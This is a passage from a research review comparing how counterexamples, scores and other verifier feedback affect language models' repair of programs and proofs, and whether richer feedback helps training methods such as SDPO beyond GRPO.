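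İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found a similar pattern in programming. He tested three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 290 cases in which none of a model's eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. Each condition allowed four new programs. The models solved 8 cases when they saw only a failed program, 11 when they also saw generic bullet points, and 26 when they saw the failed program with facts from running it on the tests. Resampling without the failed program also solved 26. The counterexamples helped, but only enough to offset the harm from including the failed program in the prompt.

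It is not settled whether real feedback helps models this small more than a placebo does. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) also found that resampling beats self-repair in small code models, but it detected no difference between real feedback and a placebo. In further tests by İşcan, runtime traces did no better than a placebo of the same shape.

A stronger model may copy its own mistakes less, like Sonnet 4.6 in the coding experiments by Yen and colleagues.

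### When a failed answer is worth keeping

Revision does better than resampling on tasks where an imperfect answer is a useful starting point. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs for 40 optimisation problems from programming contests, such as planning a patrol route. Each method could use 600,000 tokens per problem, counting both input and output. Resampling produced 96 programs per problem and earned an average rating of 1,426 on the contest's scale. A refinement method revised each program for up to six turns before starting again from the problem statement. It produced only 54 programs per problem, but its average rating was 1,560.

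Here the model could keep a working program and improve it, whereas a rejected proof may contain nothing worth keeping. The prompts also held at most two programs, the best one so far and the latest one, so the model did not have to read a long list of failures. Regular restarts kept it from using the whole budget on one bad idea. The advantage was smaller on other models. Refinement beat resampling by 78 points with GPT-5.2 and by only 25 with Gemini 3 Flash.

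Xu, Han and colleagues then tested reduced feedback. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing scalar reward with richer feedback. The full message listed the result, score and running time for individual test cases, along with error messages. The reduced message contained only the number of valid cases and the total score. When a program failed on some of its cases, the next revision fixed all of them 52% of the time with the full message, 36% with the reduced one, and 41% when only the error messages were removed.

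These better repairs did not clearly lead to better final programs. Every reduction in feedback lowered the final rating, by 13 to 42 points, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 61 points or more. With less feedback, a model that has enough tokens left may find the same fix a turn or two later. More detailed feedback would then save time without changing the final result, and its benefit would be easiest to see when the token budget is tight.

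*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for feedback over starting again. A language model wrote lists of rules that had to meet set probability thresholds, and a verifier checked them. With the same limit on the number of rounds, feedback raised verified coverage of the test cases by about 14 percentage points over independent restarts. A separate repair step also helped, though not with every model. The paper explains that a rule list often falls just short on one training case, and a single edit fixes it on every case.

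Feedback helps most with a near miss like this, where the model has to change only one thing, and much less when the model has misunderstood the task. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites earlier work on competitive programming in which repeated repair did worse than resampling because the models had not understood the problem. A trace shows what the failed program did, but the model still has to work out what the program should have done.

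### Messages that add nothing new

Counterexamples sometimes fail to help because of what else is in the prompt. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose loop invariants, and a verifier breaks each proposal into separate conditions and tests them one at a time. The next prompt lists which conditions the verifier proved, refuted or could not decide. The paper mentions in passing, without figures, that adding the verifier's concrete counterexamples did not help and often made results worse, especially with smaller models.

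In one example, the model proposed that $y = 0$ and that either $x = 1$ or $x + y = 11$. The verifier refuted $y = 0$ and proved the rest, which was enough to complete the proof. A prompt that already lists $y = 0$ as refuted identifies the faulty part more precisely than most counterexamples could. Adding a run in which $y$ is 5 lengthens the prompt but adds almost no information. The result is a reason not to send models every detail a verifier produces, but it does not show that counterexamples are useless to a model that has only been told "wrong".

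de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, separated two kinds of help in a search for numerical methods that solve physics equations while respecting conservation laws. The language model chose the structure of a method, and other programs calculated its coefficients and checked it. The checker accepted 16.7% of proposals when the model saw no record of earlier designs, 26.7% when it saw only their structure, and 55.0% when it also saw their full measurements. Choosing designs at random gave 13.3%.

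The verifier's explanations do not appear to account for this gain. In a separate test, the model received a diagnosis and a chance to refine its design after some failures, chosen at random, and made a fresh proposal after the others. The checker accepted 20 of 42 refined designs (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%). With a sample this small, a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction would be hard to rule out.

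The reason may be that the failures were so alike. Of 638 impossible designs for which the program could identify the conflicting equations, 637 broke the same global condition, so the message was nearly always the same and could not distinguish one bad design from another. The measurements of earlier designs varied much more and showed the model which structures tended to work. In this task, a record of numbers may have been more useful than an explanation of the latest failure. De Curtò and de Zarzà caution that they generated the schedules of models and roles separately for each condition, so the large difference in acceptance rates is not purely an effect of the record.

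### Exact feedback and unequal models

A model may also fail to act on feedback that contains everything it needs. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as an exact number of words or a required word in a certain position. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation and, for length, how many words to add or delete. The models had up to eight revisions, and the same program determined whether they had succeeded.

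Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Model size alone does not explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B, which is four times larger, reached 56.0%. Better first drafts do not explain them either. When Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of models the same drafts to revise to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B still beat three other small models by 42 to 77 points.

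Some models barely reacted to the instructions. One Qwen3 model's typical change in length was zero for requests ranging from deleting 10 words to adding 20. In failed runs, models also tended to return to earlier drafts word for word. Removing the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and its feedback changed how often models escaped these repetitions, but did not reliably raise their final success rate.

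The experiment had no arm without feedback, so it measures how well models follow exact corrections, not how much the corrections help. But it still shows that generalising from GPT-4 or from models with a billion parameters is risky. If a model cannot delete 10 words when asked, a null result is weak evidence about the feedback message. The strongest current models rarely have this problem, at least with requirements this simple.

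### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test keeps the task, the specification, the verifier and the failed answer the same and changes only the message. To find out whether a counterexample is better than a score, it needs at least five conditions:

- a fresh attempt from the original prompt
- the failed answer with a bare rejection
- the failed answer with its score
- the failed answer with its counterexample
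- the failed answer with a counterexample from another task.

If the real counterexample leads to more correct answers than the mismatched one, the model is using its content and not just reacting to a longer prompt. If it leads to more correct answers than the score, it is the better feedback for repair. Repair is worth doing only if it also produces more correct answers than a fresh attempt. Li and Li included all of these conditions except the score, while Xu, Han and colleagues compared a score with a fuller message but had no mismatched feedback. Giving the model the counterexample without the failed answer would show whether it does better when it cannot copy its mistake.

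Repair can use far more tokens than resampling for the same number of attempts. In the long Lean runs, Qwen read about 9,100 tokens for each attempt with its history of proofs and errors, but only 115 for each fresh attempt. With a budget of 200,000 tokens each, repair was 26 points behind resampling, though the difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests. When only generated tokens were counted, the two were level at 20,000. The right measure depends on what the user pays for, since providers usually charge less for reading a token than for generating one.

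A fair comparison of repair with independent sampling also has to use the same generation settings for both. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five independent samples on simple programming tasks. Repair did at least as well for the three stronger of four models, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens across all four. But during repair the models always chose the most likely next token, while the independent samples used a setting that makes the output more varied. The difference in results could come from the feedback, this setting, or both.

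The final evaluation also needs tests that the feedback never reveals, to catch programs that handle only the cases shown. İşcan counted a program as a success only if it also passed tests absent from the prompt. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) also kept hidden outcomes out of the repair messages when it compared raw error messages with more structured ones.

Finally, the experiment has to be large enough to detect the effect. Detecting a rise in success from 60% to 65% with the usual statistical standards takes about 1,500 problems per condition if each condition uses different problems. Using the same problems in every condition lowers that number, often by a lot, but 11 problems or 42 refined designs can reveal only very large effects.

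## Which counterexamples help a language model most?

A wrong candidate usually fails on many cases, and the verifier has to choose which ones to return. The faulty `largest` program, for instance, fails on [-1], on [-3, -1] and on any list of a thousand negative numbers. The verifier must also choose how to describe the failure and how much earlier feedback to repeat. Several experiments vary these choices, but almost every condition gives the model concrete information. The results are therefore of little use for comparing counterexamples with scores, but they help explain why the same kind of feedback works well in one system and poorly in another.

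### Chosen examples and random ones

In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues had a model work out a hidden regular expression using only strings labelled as matching or not matching. When the model's guess was wrong, a teacher program compared it with the target and returned strings that only one of the two accepted.

The baseline model sees correctly labelled strings drawn at random instead of counterexamples, starting with 3 and rising to as many as 3,000. The model with counterexamples starts from at most 8 labelled strings and receives up to 250 more in each of up to 12 rounds. Both models can therefore see about the same number of examples, and neither receives a score.

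The difficulty of an expression depends mostly on how deeply it nests repetition. The expression `a*` (any number of a's) has depth 1, and `(a*b)*` has depth 2. On the hardest group of simple expressions, at depth 4, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 3.2% of runs with random strings and 23.8% with counterexamples. Adding a prompt to reflect on the last failure and a loop that repairs bad guesses raised the second figure to 38.1%. On the hardest group from a second set, with a richer syntax closer to what programmers use, the success rates for the same three setups were 38.9%, 68.5% and 74.1%. Counterexamples alone therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement on each set.

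A nearly correct guess disagrees with the target on few strings. Every counterexample is one of these strings, but random examples seldom include any. This fits the finding that the choice of examples made no difference on expressions without repetition, where every method always succeeded.

The benefit also depended on the model. At depth 3, using the full method instead of random strings raised success from 14.3% to 38.1% for Qwen3-235B and from 19.0% to 76.2% for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.4 improved from 14.3% to 57.1% at medium reasoning effort and from 75.0% to 85.7% at its highest setting, so it did better with random strings at the highest setting than with the full method at medium. At depth 4, the hardest group, GPT-5.4 at its highest setting solved 85.7% of the expressions with the full method, but Liu and colleagues report no random-string result for comparison, so the size of the gain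 is unknown.

### One example that stands for many

If a guess wrongly rejects the string `S2#run`, it may reject the other strings from `S0#run` to `S9#run` for the same reason. Liu and colleagues therefore had the teacher return *clustered* counterexamples such as `S[0-9]#run`, which stands for all ten strings. To build one, the teacher makes an automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which the guess and the target disagree, then merges characters that lead from one state to the same next state.

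The table shows the percentage of expressions that gpt-oss-120b solved in one run each. Every row except the first uses counterexamples, which are clustered unless the row is labeled otherwise.

| Version | Simple, depth 1 | Simple, depth 2 | Simple, depth 3 | Richer syntax, depth 1 | Richer syntax, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 52 | 14 | 19 | 67 | 39 |
| Counterexamples without the aids | 86 | 71 | 62 | 71 | 56 |
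| Full method | 100 | 86 | 76 | 81 | 78 |
| Full method, individual strings | 90 | 48 | 52 | 76 | 61 |
| Full method, no instruction to keep it simple | 100 | 86 | 71 | 76 | 83 |
| Full method, no reflection | 95 | 76 | 76 | 86 | 89 |
| Full method, no repair loop | 86 | 67 | 67 | 76 | 78 |

Each column covers about 20 expressions, so one expression changes the success rate by about five percentage points, and the small differences mean little. For example, reflection seems to help on one set and hurt on the other. Clustering has a clearer effect. At depth 2 on the simple set, replacing clusters with individual strings lowered success from 86% to 48%. Clusters without reflection or repair still achieved 71%, so clustering mattered more in that setting than reflection and repair together.

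A cluster takes up less of the prompt than ten separate strings, and it shows directly that the digit doesn't matter, which the model would otherwise have to infer. It also leaves room for other kinds of mistake, since a batch of 250 individual strings may contain many versions of the same one. Liu and colleagues did not vary compactness, generality and diversity separately, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them alone.

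He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*, came closer to isolating the effect of generality. They described the same test failure in two ways. The ordinary description gave the input, the expected output and the actual output. The other presented the failure as a violation of a general property. For the `largest` program, the property could be that the result must be an item in the list, which 0 is not. On hard programming-contest problems, one repair attempt raised success from 28.1% to 32.0% with the ordinary description and to 36.2% with the property.

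The verifier still has to pick a useful property. A correct `largest` program satisfies the rule that no item may be larger than the result, but checking this rule would not catch the faulty program when it returns 0 for [-3, -1]. A practical advantage of using a property is that the verifier can check it without knowing the correct output.

In He and colleagues' full system, the Property-Generated Solver, a language model writes the properties, so some are wrong. Because wrong properties produce false counterexamples, the system discards any property that contradicts the public tests. The properties helped mainly after this filtering. When He and colleagues added the system's components one at a time, unfiltered properties raised success by only 1.3 percentage points, and the filter added another 3.1.

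### The shortest failing input

He and colleagues also compared nine ways to choose among failing inputs. They ranked the inputs separately by number of program lines executed, running time and token count, and returned the lowest, middle or highest case on each measure. The table gives the gains for token count, in percentage points over the first attempt, averaged over three models.

| Benchmark | First attempt (%) | Longest input | Middle input | Shortest input |
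|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 76.0 | +9.1 | +10.2 | +13.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 36.4 | +5.2 | +5.6 | +6.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 10.5 | +2.2 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| HumanEval | 85.8 | +6.1 | +6.5 | +7.0 |
| MBPP | 65.3 | +7.2 | +7.4 | +7.6 |
| SWE-bench | 16.6 | +3.2 | +3.4 | +3.7 |

LiveCodeBench contains contest problems, HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming exercises, and SWE-bench contains bugs from real software projects. The shortest input was best or tied for best on five of the six benchmarks. On HumanEval, the input that executed the fewest lines was better by 0.1 points.

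He and colleagues conclude that token count is the best measure of simplicity, but the evidence is thin, because outside the easy contest problems, choosing the case with the quickest run or the fewest lines came within 0.4 points of choosing the one with the fewest tokens. The evidence that simple cases beat complicated ones is stronger. On every measure and benchmark, the case that scored lowest did at least as well as the middle and highest ones. A short input also produces a short run, which a model can trace more easily. For example, with [-1], the `largest` program goes through its loop once.

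Even the longest input gave more than half the gain of the shortest on every benchmark, though part of any gain comes from having a second attempt. In a separate test, the shortest input reportedly scored 2.8 points higher than a randomly chosen failing one. However, the 64.4% baseline in that test equals the model's reported success rate without any refinement, so the 2.8 points may include the benefit of receiving any feedback at all.

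These results do not conflict with Jha and Seshia's theorem on minimal counterexamples, which ignores the number of rounds.

He and colleagues return one short case, while Liu and colleagues return up to 250 at a time. Both approaches can work, probably because the tasks differ. A programming problem describes what the program should do, so one case may be enough to expose the bug. In the regular-expression task, the examples are the only description of the target, and a single string leaves too many possible expressions.

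### How much history to keep

In *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, Medley and Manolios (2026) tested whether models benefit from seeing their earlier failures. The models had to use the ACL2s theorem prover to prove that functions always stop. The usual method is to find a *measure*, a whole number that gets smaller with every recursive call.

One of their functions takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and calls itself with $3a$ and $2b$ as long as $a$ is positive and less than $b$. Suppose a model proposes $b - a$ as the measure. The inputs $a = 1$ and $b = 10$ are a counterexample, because the next call uses 3 and 20 and the measure rises from 9 to 17. The measure $3b/a$, rounded down, works because each call cuts the ratio of $b$ to $a$ by a third.

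Medley and Manolios tested four levels of feedback, each of which included everything in the level before:

1. nothing
2. the last measure the model proposed
3. any syntax or type errors in that measure
4. the reason the proof failed, which was a counterexample if the prover found one and a diagnosis of the failed proof if it did not.

The experiments also compared showing the model this information for its latest attempt only with showing it for all its attempts. Both models tested, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, did best with the fullest feedback on the latest attempt alone. Adding feedback on earlier attempts made results worse. Showing the prover's complete output, as a human user would see it, also led to worse results than showing a shorter selection.

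For gpt-oss-120b, giving no feedback ranked among the top four settings, and resampling also did well in other experiments. The counterexamples' own contribution is unclear because the fullest level of feedback combines them with other diagnoses. The model's errors in writing its measures, such as unbalanced parentheses, were also more common than failed proofs.

The harm from history can be reconciled with the regular-expression results, even though Liu and colleagues keep every counterexample in the prompt. A labelled string is a fact about the target, so it constrains every later guess, while an error message about an abandoned measure may be irrelevant to the next one. Liu and colleagues' reflection prompt also shows only the latest failed expression. It might therefore be sensible to keep the cases that every candidate must handle and drop old candidates and the errors specific to them.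 Neither study tests this policy directly, but it fits Li and Li's finding that models copy failed proofs from their prompts.

A model can also remember a counterexample without learning from it. In one of Medley and Manolios's runs, gpt-oss-120b repeatedly wrote that its measure failed for $y = 1$. Each time, it changed only a constant in the formula, from 3121 to 3122, then 3123, and so on, until it filled its context. More failing values would not obviously have helped, because the model needed a reason why the whole family of formulas was wrong.

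### Pointing to the faulty step

Some systems try to supply that reason by finding the mistake in the model's reasoning. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for loop invariants. When an invariant fails, its tool, LORIS, prompts the model to prove in ordinary language that the invariant should have worked. A language model translates each step of the proof into logic, and a solver reports any step that does not follow.

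In one of their examples, a counter $j$ starts at 1 and rises by 1 until it exceeds $m$, while $a$ goes up or down by 1 on each pass. The model had to show that $a$ ends between $-m$ and $m$. It proposed correct invariants but left out the upper limit on $j$. In its proof, it wrote that $j$ equals $m + 1$ when the loop ends, although its invariants imply only that $j$ is greater than $m$. When LORIS reported this step, the model added the missing limit.

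A counterexample would have been harder to interpret than the faulty step, which leads more directly to the omission. For example, the state $m = 1$, $j = 10$, $a = 5$ satisfies all the proposed invariants but violates the conclusion. The real program never reaches that state. The model would have to recognize this, determine why its invariants allow the state, and trace the problem to $j$.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of runs on 460 programs, compared with 84.6% and 84.9% for two systems that give the model counterexamples. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to LORIS's more precise feedback. But the systems also differ in what they ask the model to write and how they assemble the final invariant, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback. LORIS also used more tokens per success with GPT-4.1. It had no advantage with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, succeeding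 in 81.9% of runs compared with 82.6% for the better of the other two systems.

Local feedback can also keep a model working on the wrong problem. In one failed case, the proof depended on noticing that one branch of the program was unreachable. GPT-4.1 assumed the branch was reachable, and after feedback it tried to repair its reasoning about that branch instead of rechecking the assumption.

When a proof has several faults, the order in which the model addresses them matters. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (2026) gives the example of a binary search whose invariants include limits on the search positions and claims about the values there. Without the limits, a counterexample to the claims can be meaningless. One model working without them reported a violation at position 1, although the claim covered only position 2.

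The paper's system, TopoVerus, works with Verus, a Rust verifier that often reports only which condition failed, so the model writes its own counterexample before attempting a repair. The counterexample consists of a program state, a short run from that state, and the condition that the run violates. Before any reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned to use this format repaired 50.5% of 471 proofs, while one fine-tuned to write an ordinary explanation repaired 39.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised the first model's rate to 61.6%, using a reward for establishing basic invariants first.

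No verifier checks these counterexamples, and some are false. To find out whether they help anyway, the paper passed them to three other models along with 118 failed proofs and their error messages. The percentages it reports correspond to these numbers of repairs:

| Source of the diagnosis | DeepSeek-V4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 14 | 37 | 16 |
| Counterexample, before reinforcement learning | 18 | 38 | 15 |
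| Counterexample, after full training | 23 | 46 | 18 |

The paper's headline improvement is DeepSeek-V4's rise from 14 repairs to 23, or 64.3%. Before reinforcement learning, the counterexample format made almost no difference to two of the three models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning which counterexamples lead to repairs rather than from the format.

A verifier can also locate mistakes by giving the model smaller problems. Medley and Manolios had ACL2s split each function into its loops, then asked the model for a measure for each loop the prover could not handle alone. This solved 39% more problems than the model by itself. The prover had to do the splitting, because explaining in the prompt how to split the problem brought no major improvement.

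*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a similar system for verified programs in Lean. The system breaks a difficult proof into smaller claims, checks each one, and uses Lean's error messages to decide whether to repair a claim, split it further or give up on it. For a function that joins two arrays, it proved separately that the result has the right length, that the first part matches the first array, and that the rest matches the second. Repairing whole answers had failed on this task.

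On a pilot set of 26 tasks, direct repair solved 12 (46.2%) and the full system solved 18 (69.2%), both with GPT-5.3 Codex. But the full system made 3,231 model calls, about 20 times as many as direct repair, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Comparing two earlier versions of the system is more informative. With shallow splitting and no strong repair loop, the system solved 7 tasks. Adding repair guided by Lean's errors raised this to 14, with only 18% more calls.

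The advantage did not carry over to 30 tasks from a real cryptography library. Direct repair solved three of them, direct repair with extra Lean tools solved five, and the full system solved two. Tan reports that the full system often split proofs into pieces that it could not repair. Locating a failure in a smaller claim helps only if proving that claim would bring the model closer to the full proof.

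### When the model ignores the example

Language models do not always stay consistent with the counterexamples in their prompts, so Liu and colleagues added a repair loop. It checks the syntax of each guess and tests the guess on every stored example. If the guess fails, the loop shows the model its errors and has it try again, up to three times. If every try fails, the loop keeps the guess with the highest scalar score, which depends half on valid syntax and half on the share of examples the guess gets right.

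Removing the loop lowered success by 10 to 19 points on the simple expressions, but by at most 5 on the richer ones. When the model proposed ten expressions per round and the program kept the best-scoring one, the results were no better than with clustered counterexamples and a single guess, so the loop's gain does not come simply from producing more guesses.

In a version with individual strings and no aids, a bare prompt led to success on 14% of depth-1 expressions. Adding an explanation of the required syntax and answer format raised this to 71%. Many of the failures with the bare prompt were probably answers that the checker could not use, rather than failures to use feedback.

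Models may also fail to use feedback they can understand. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, with a full solution if one existed, and wrote a critique that explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The experiment tests whether a model can use nearly ideal help, although that help is a critique rather than a counterexample.

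Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On competition mathematics, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. On graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the strongest model in the test, most of the remaining errors came from failing to use sound feedback rather than from faults in the feedback.

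On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options instead of trying the others. Sampling more randomly and banning earlier wrong answers helped, but did not close the gap. Jiang and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the models' confidence and their familiarity with the subject, but found none.

The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest newer models respond well to exact corrections on writing tasks but have much more trouble acting on a critique of a proof strategy. Jiang and colleagues also found that different models got stuck on different questions. When a model repeatedly fails to use a valid counterexample, passing the task to another model may work better than looking for a clearer counterexample.

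## Does richer feedback improve training as well as prompting?

A counterexample in a prompt helps only with the task at hand, whereas training can prevent the same mistake on the model's first attempt at later tasks. But most training relies on a scalar reward, which provides little or nothing to learn from when the model almost always fails. Richer feedback could provide more to learn from in those cases, if there is a good way to turn text into weight updates.

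### Why a scalar reward stalls on hard tasks

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. The first success comes on attempt $k$ with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}p$, so the average wait is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k(1-p)^{k-1}p = \frac{1}{p}$$

With $p$ at 1%, the model needs 100 attempts on average to earn its first reward.

GRPO makes no update when a whole group receives the same reward. With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of $G$ attempts, this happens with probability

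$$(1-p)^G + p^G$$

For groups of eight and $p$ at 1%, the first term is $0.99^8$, or about 0.92, and the second is negligible, so about 92% of groups produce no update. On average it takes 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one update from this task, and that update usually depends on a single success.

Larger groups don't solve the problem. In a group of 64, every attempt still fails 53% of the time, and the group takes eight times as many attempts as a group of eight. The stall becomes less common as the model improves. At $p$ = 10%, 43% of groups of eight produce no update, and at 50% fewer than 1% do.

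### Rereading a failed attempt

Hübotter and colleagues call their method of training on rich feedback Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). *Distillation* means training one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In *self-distillation* both are the same model, but the teacher has extra information in its prompt. SDPO repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at a task.
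2. The verifier runs each attempt and returns its output, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. The model receives the task again with this feedback. It doesn't write a new answer. Instead, it goes through its old attempt token by token and recomputes how likely each possible next token is.
4. Training moves the original probabilities, computed without the feedback, towards the recomputed ones.

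The third step adds little cost, because scoring existing text is much faster than generating new text. The method is a policy gradient like GRPO, but with a different advantage:

$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i,t} = r_i - \bar{r} \qquad\qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_{i,t}(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feedback on attempt $i$, and $v$ is any token that could come next. GRPO's advantage is the same for every token in an attempt. SDPO's advantage is positive for tokens that the feedback makes more likely, negative for those it makes less likely, and close to zero for the rest.

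After `best =` in the faulty `largest` program, the model might originally give the token `0` a probability of 0.6 and `numbers`, the start of `numbers[0]`, a probability of 0.2. After the model reads that the program returned 0 for [-3, -1], these probabilities might change to 0.15 and 0.7. The advantages would then be $\log(0.15/0.6)$, or about -1.4, for `0` and $\log(0.7/0.2)$, or about 1.3, for `numbers`. The probabilities of the tokens in the correct loop below would hardly change.

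This works only if the model connects the feedback to the right line. In a demonstration by Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$ and received the feedback "Don't include n." The recomputed probabilities changed mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range.

The teacher also has to stay fairly stable. When it changed fully with every update, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the original weights, and 50.6% with one that could drift only slowly from them.

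### What SDPO gained on its training problems

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated programs. But the model trained on all 131 problems, using a random half of the tests that produced the final scores, so the comparison measures progress on familiar problems.

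SDPO uses different information from GRPO and also gives each token its own advantage. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over the tokens in each program, leaving one number per program, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. The feedback therefore helped even when it was reduced to a single number per program.

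The feedback included more than counterexamples. If another attempt in the group had passed, the teacher saw that program as a sample solution. By default it saw the test output only when there was no such solution. After 60 training steps, the results were:

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9 |
| A passing program from the same group | 42.6 |
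| Both kinds | 48.3 |
| Both kinds and the failed attempt | 44.5 |

Test output alone comes closest to training on counterexamples, and it had the lowest score. It did no better than GRPO's 41.2%, although GRPO had 80 steps. Adding test output to the passing programs raised the score by almost six points, probably because it gave the model something to learn from when a whole group had failed. Including the failed attempt made training worse. It also made the teacher more likely to repeat the old mistake. Before training, 30% of the teacher's new answers produced the same test output as the failed attempt, compared with 10% when the prompt omitted it. The Lean experiments by Li and Li found similar copying in prompting.

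SDPO's lead over GRPO also depended on model strength. The lead was large for Qwen3-8B but small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. A weak model may change the wrong tokens when it reads the feedback, and training then reinforces those changes.

### What happened on new problems

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) repeated the coding experiment in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, keeping half of the problems out of training. They trained three models for 200 steps, four times with each method. The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved.

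| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | -2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | -0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | -9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO's programs usually passed tests that the model had never seen, so it had learned to solve the training problems rather than just fit the visible tests. The skill did not carry over to other problems. After 80 steps, roughly where the original comparison ended, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems, as Hübotter and colleagues had found. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on both Qwen3 models, but not on Olmo.

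The training set had only about 65 problems, which makes memorising easy, and SDPO might do better with a larger set. But training with GRPO on the same problems still improved performance on new ones.

The original paper also reported that SDPO outscored GRPO on science questions and tool use, 70.2% to 66.6%. Those experiments had no test output, and the only feedback was a successful attempt from the same group. When Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the comparison, the two methods scored about the same on the subject they trained on, with 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO. Training with SDPO on any one of four sciences lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly. When the methods trained on tool use instead, SDPO slightly raised accuracy in the other areas and GRPO slightly lowered it.

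Adhinarta and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on what an ideal teacher would do. If $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this teacher would assign the probabilities

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how far it moves from the current model. It would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, however the answer was written. They prove that training towards such a teacher moves the weights in the same direction as the policy gradient on the reward. SDPO's actual update should then point roughly the same way as GRPO's.

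To test this, they measured the cosine similarity between each method's first update and GRPO's update on the new problems. A positive value means a small step should help on those problems, and a negative value means it should hurt. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity was 0.12 for GRPO and -0.17 for SDPO. For Olmo, it was 0.42 for GRPO and 0.06 for SDPO. For Qwen3-14B, the uncertainty was too large to tell the methods apart. SDPO's updates varied much less from run to run, but they optimized for something other than general success.

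A real teacher that has just seen one passing program may favour that program's approach over other correct ones. This would fit their finding that Qwen3-14B wrote fewer distinct solutions to each problem after SDPO training than after GRPO. They did not repeat the experiment with test output alone, so it is unclear whether counterexamples without sample solutions would generalise better.

Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO to search for a solution to a single hard task, where memorising the problem does no harm. They updated the weights after every 16 attempts. On the nine problems where retrying with feedback had done no better than sampling afresh, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for fresh sampling. After 321 attempts, it solved one problem that neither of the other methods solved in 2,750. GRPO could not have started learning on these tasks until it had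 found a solution. SDPO succeeded by accumulating many small corrections. Reading the feedback once was not enough, because the teacher's own first answers were almost always wrong.

### Does the teacher use what it sees?

Training with a privileged teacher can raise scores even if the privileged information contributes nothing. Adhinarta and colleagues showed this with a placebo test of On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a related method for mathematics in which the teacher sees a worked solution. In the original version of OPSD, the teacher also uses Qwen3's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning before an answer, while the student does not use this mode.

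Qwen3-8B initially averaged 19.3% on three sets of competition problems with thinking mode off. OPSD raised this to 33.1% when the teacher was given the correct solution, 33.2% when it was given the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when it was given no solution. When the teacher's thinking mode was off, the student stayed between 19% and 20.4% regardless of which solution, if any, the teacher was given. The student had learned to write long reasoning in a mode meant for short answers, and the solutions had no detectable benefit.

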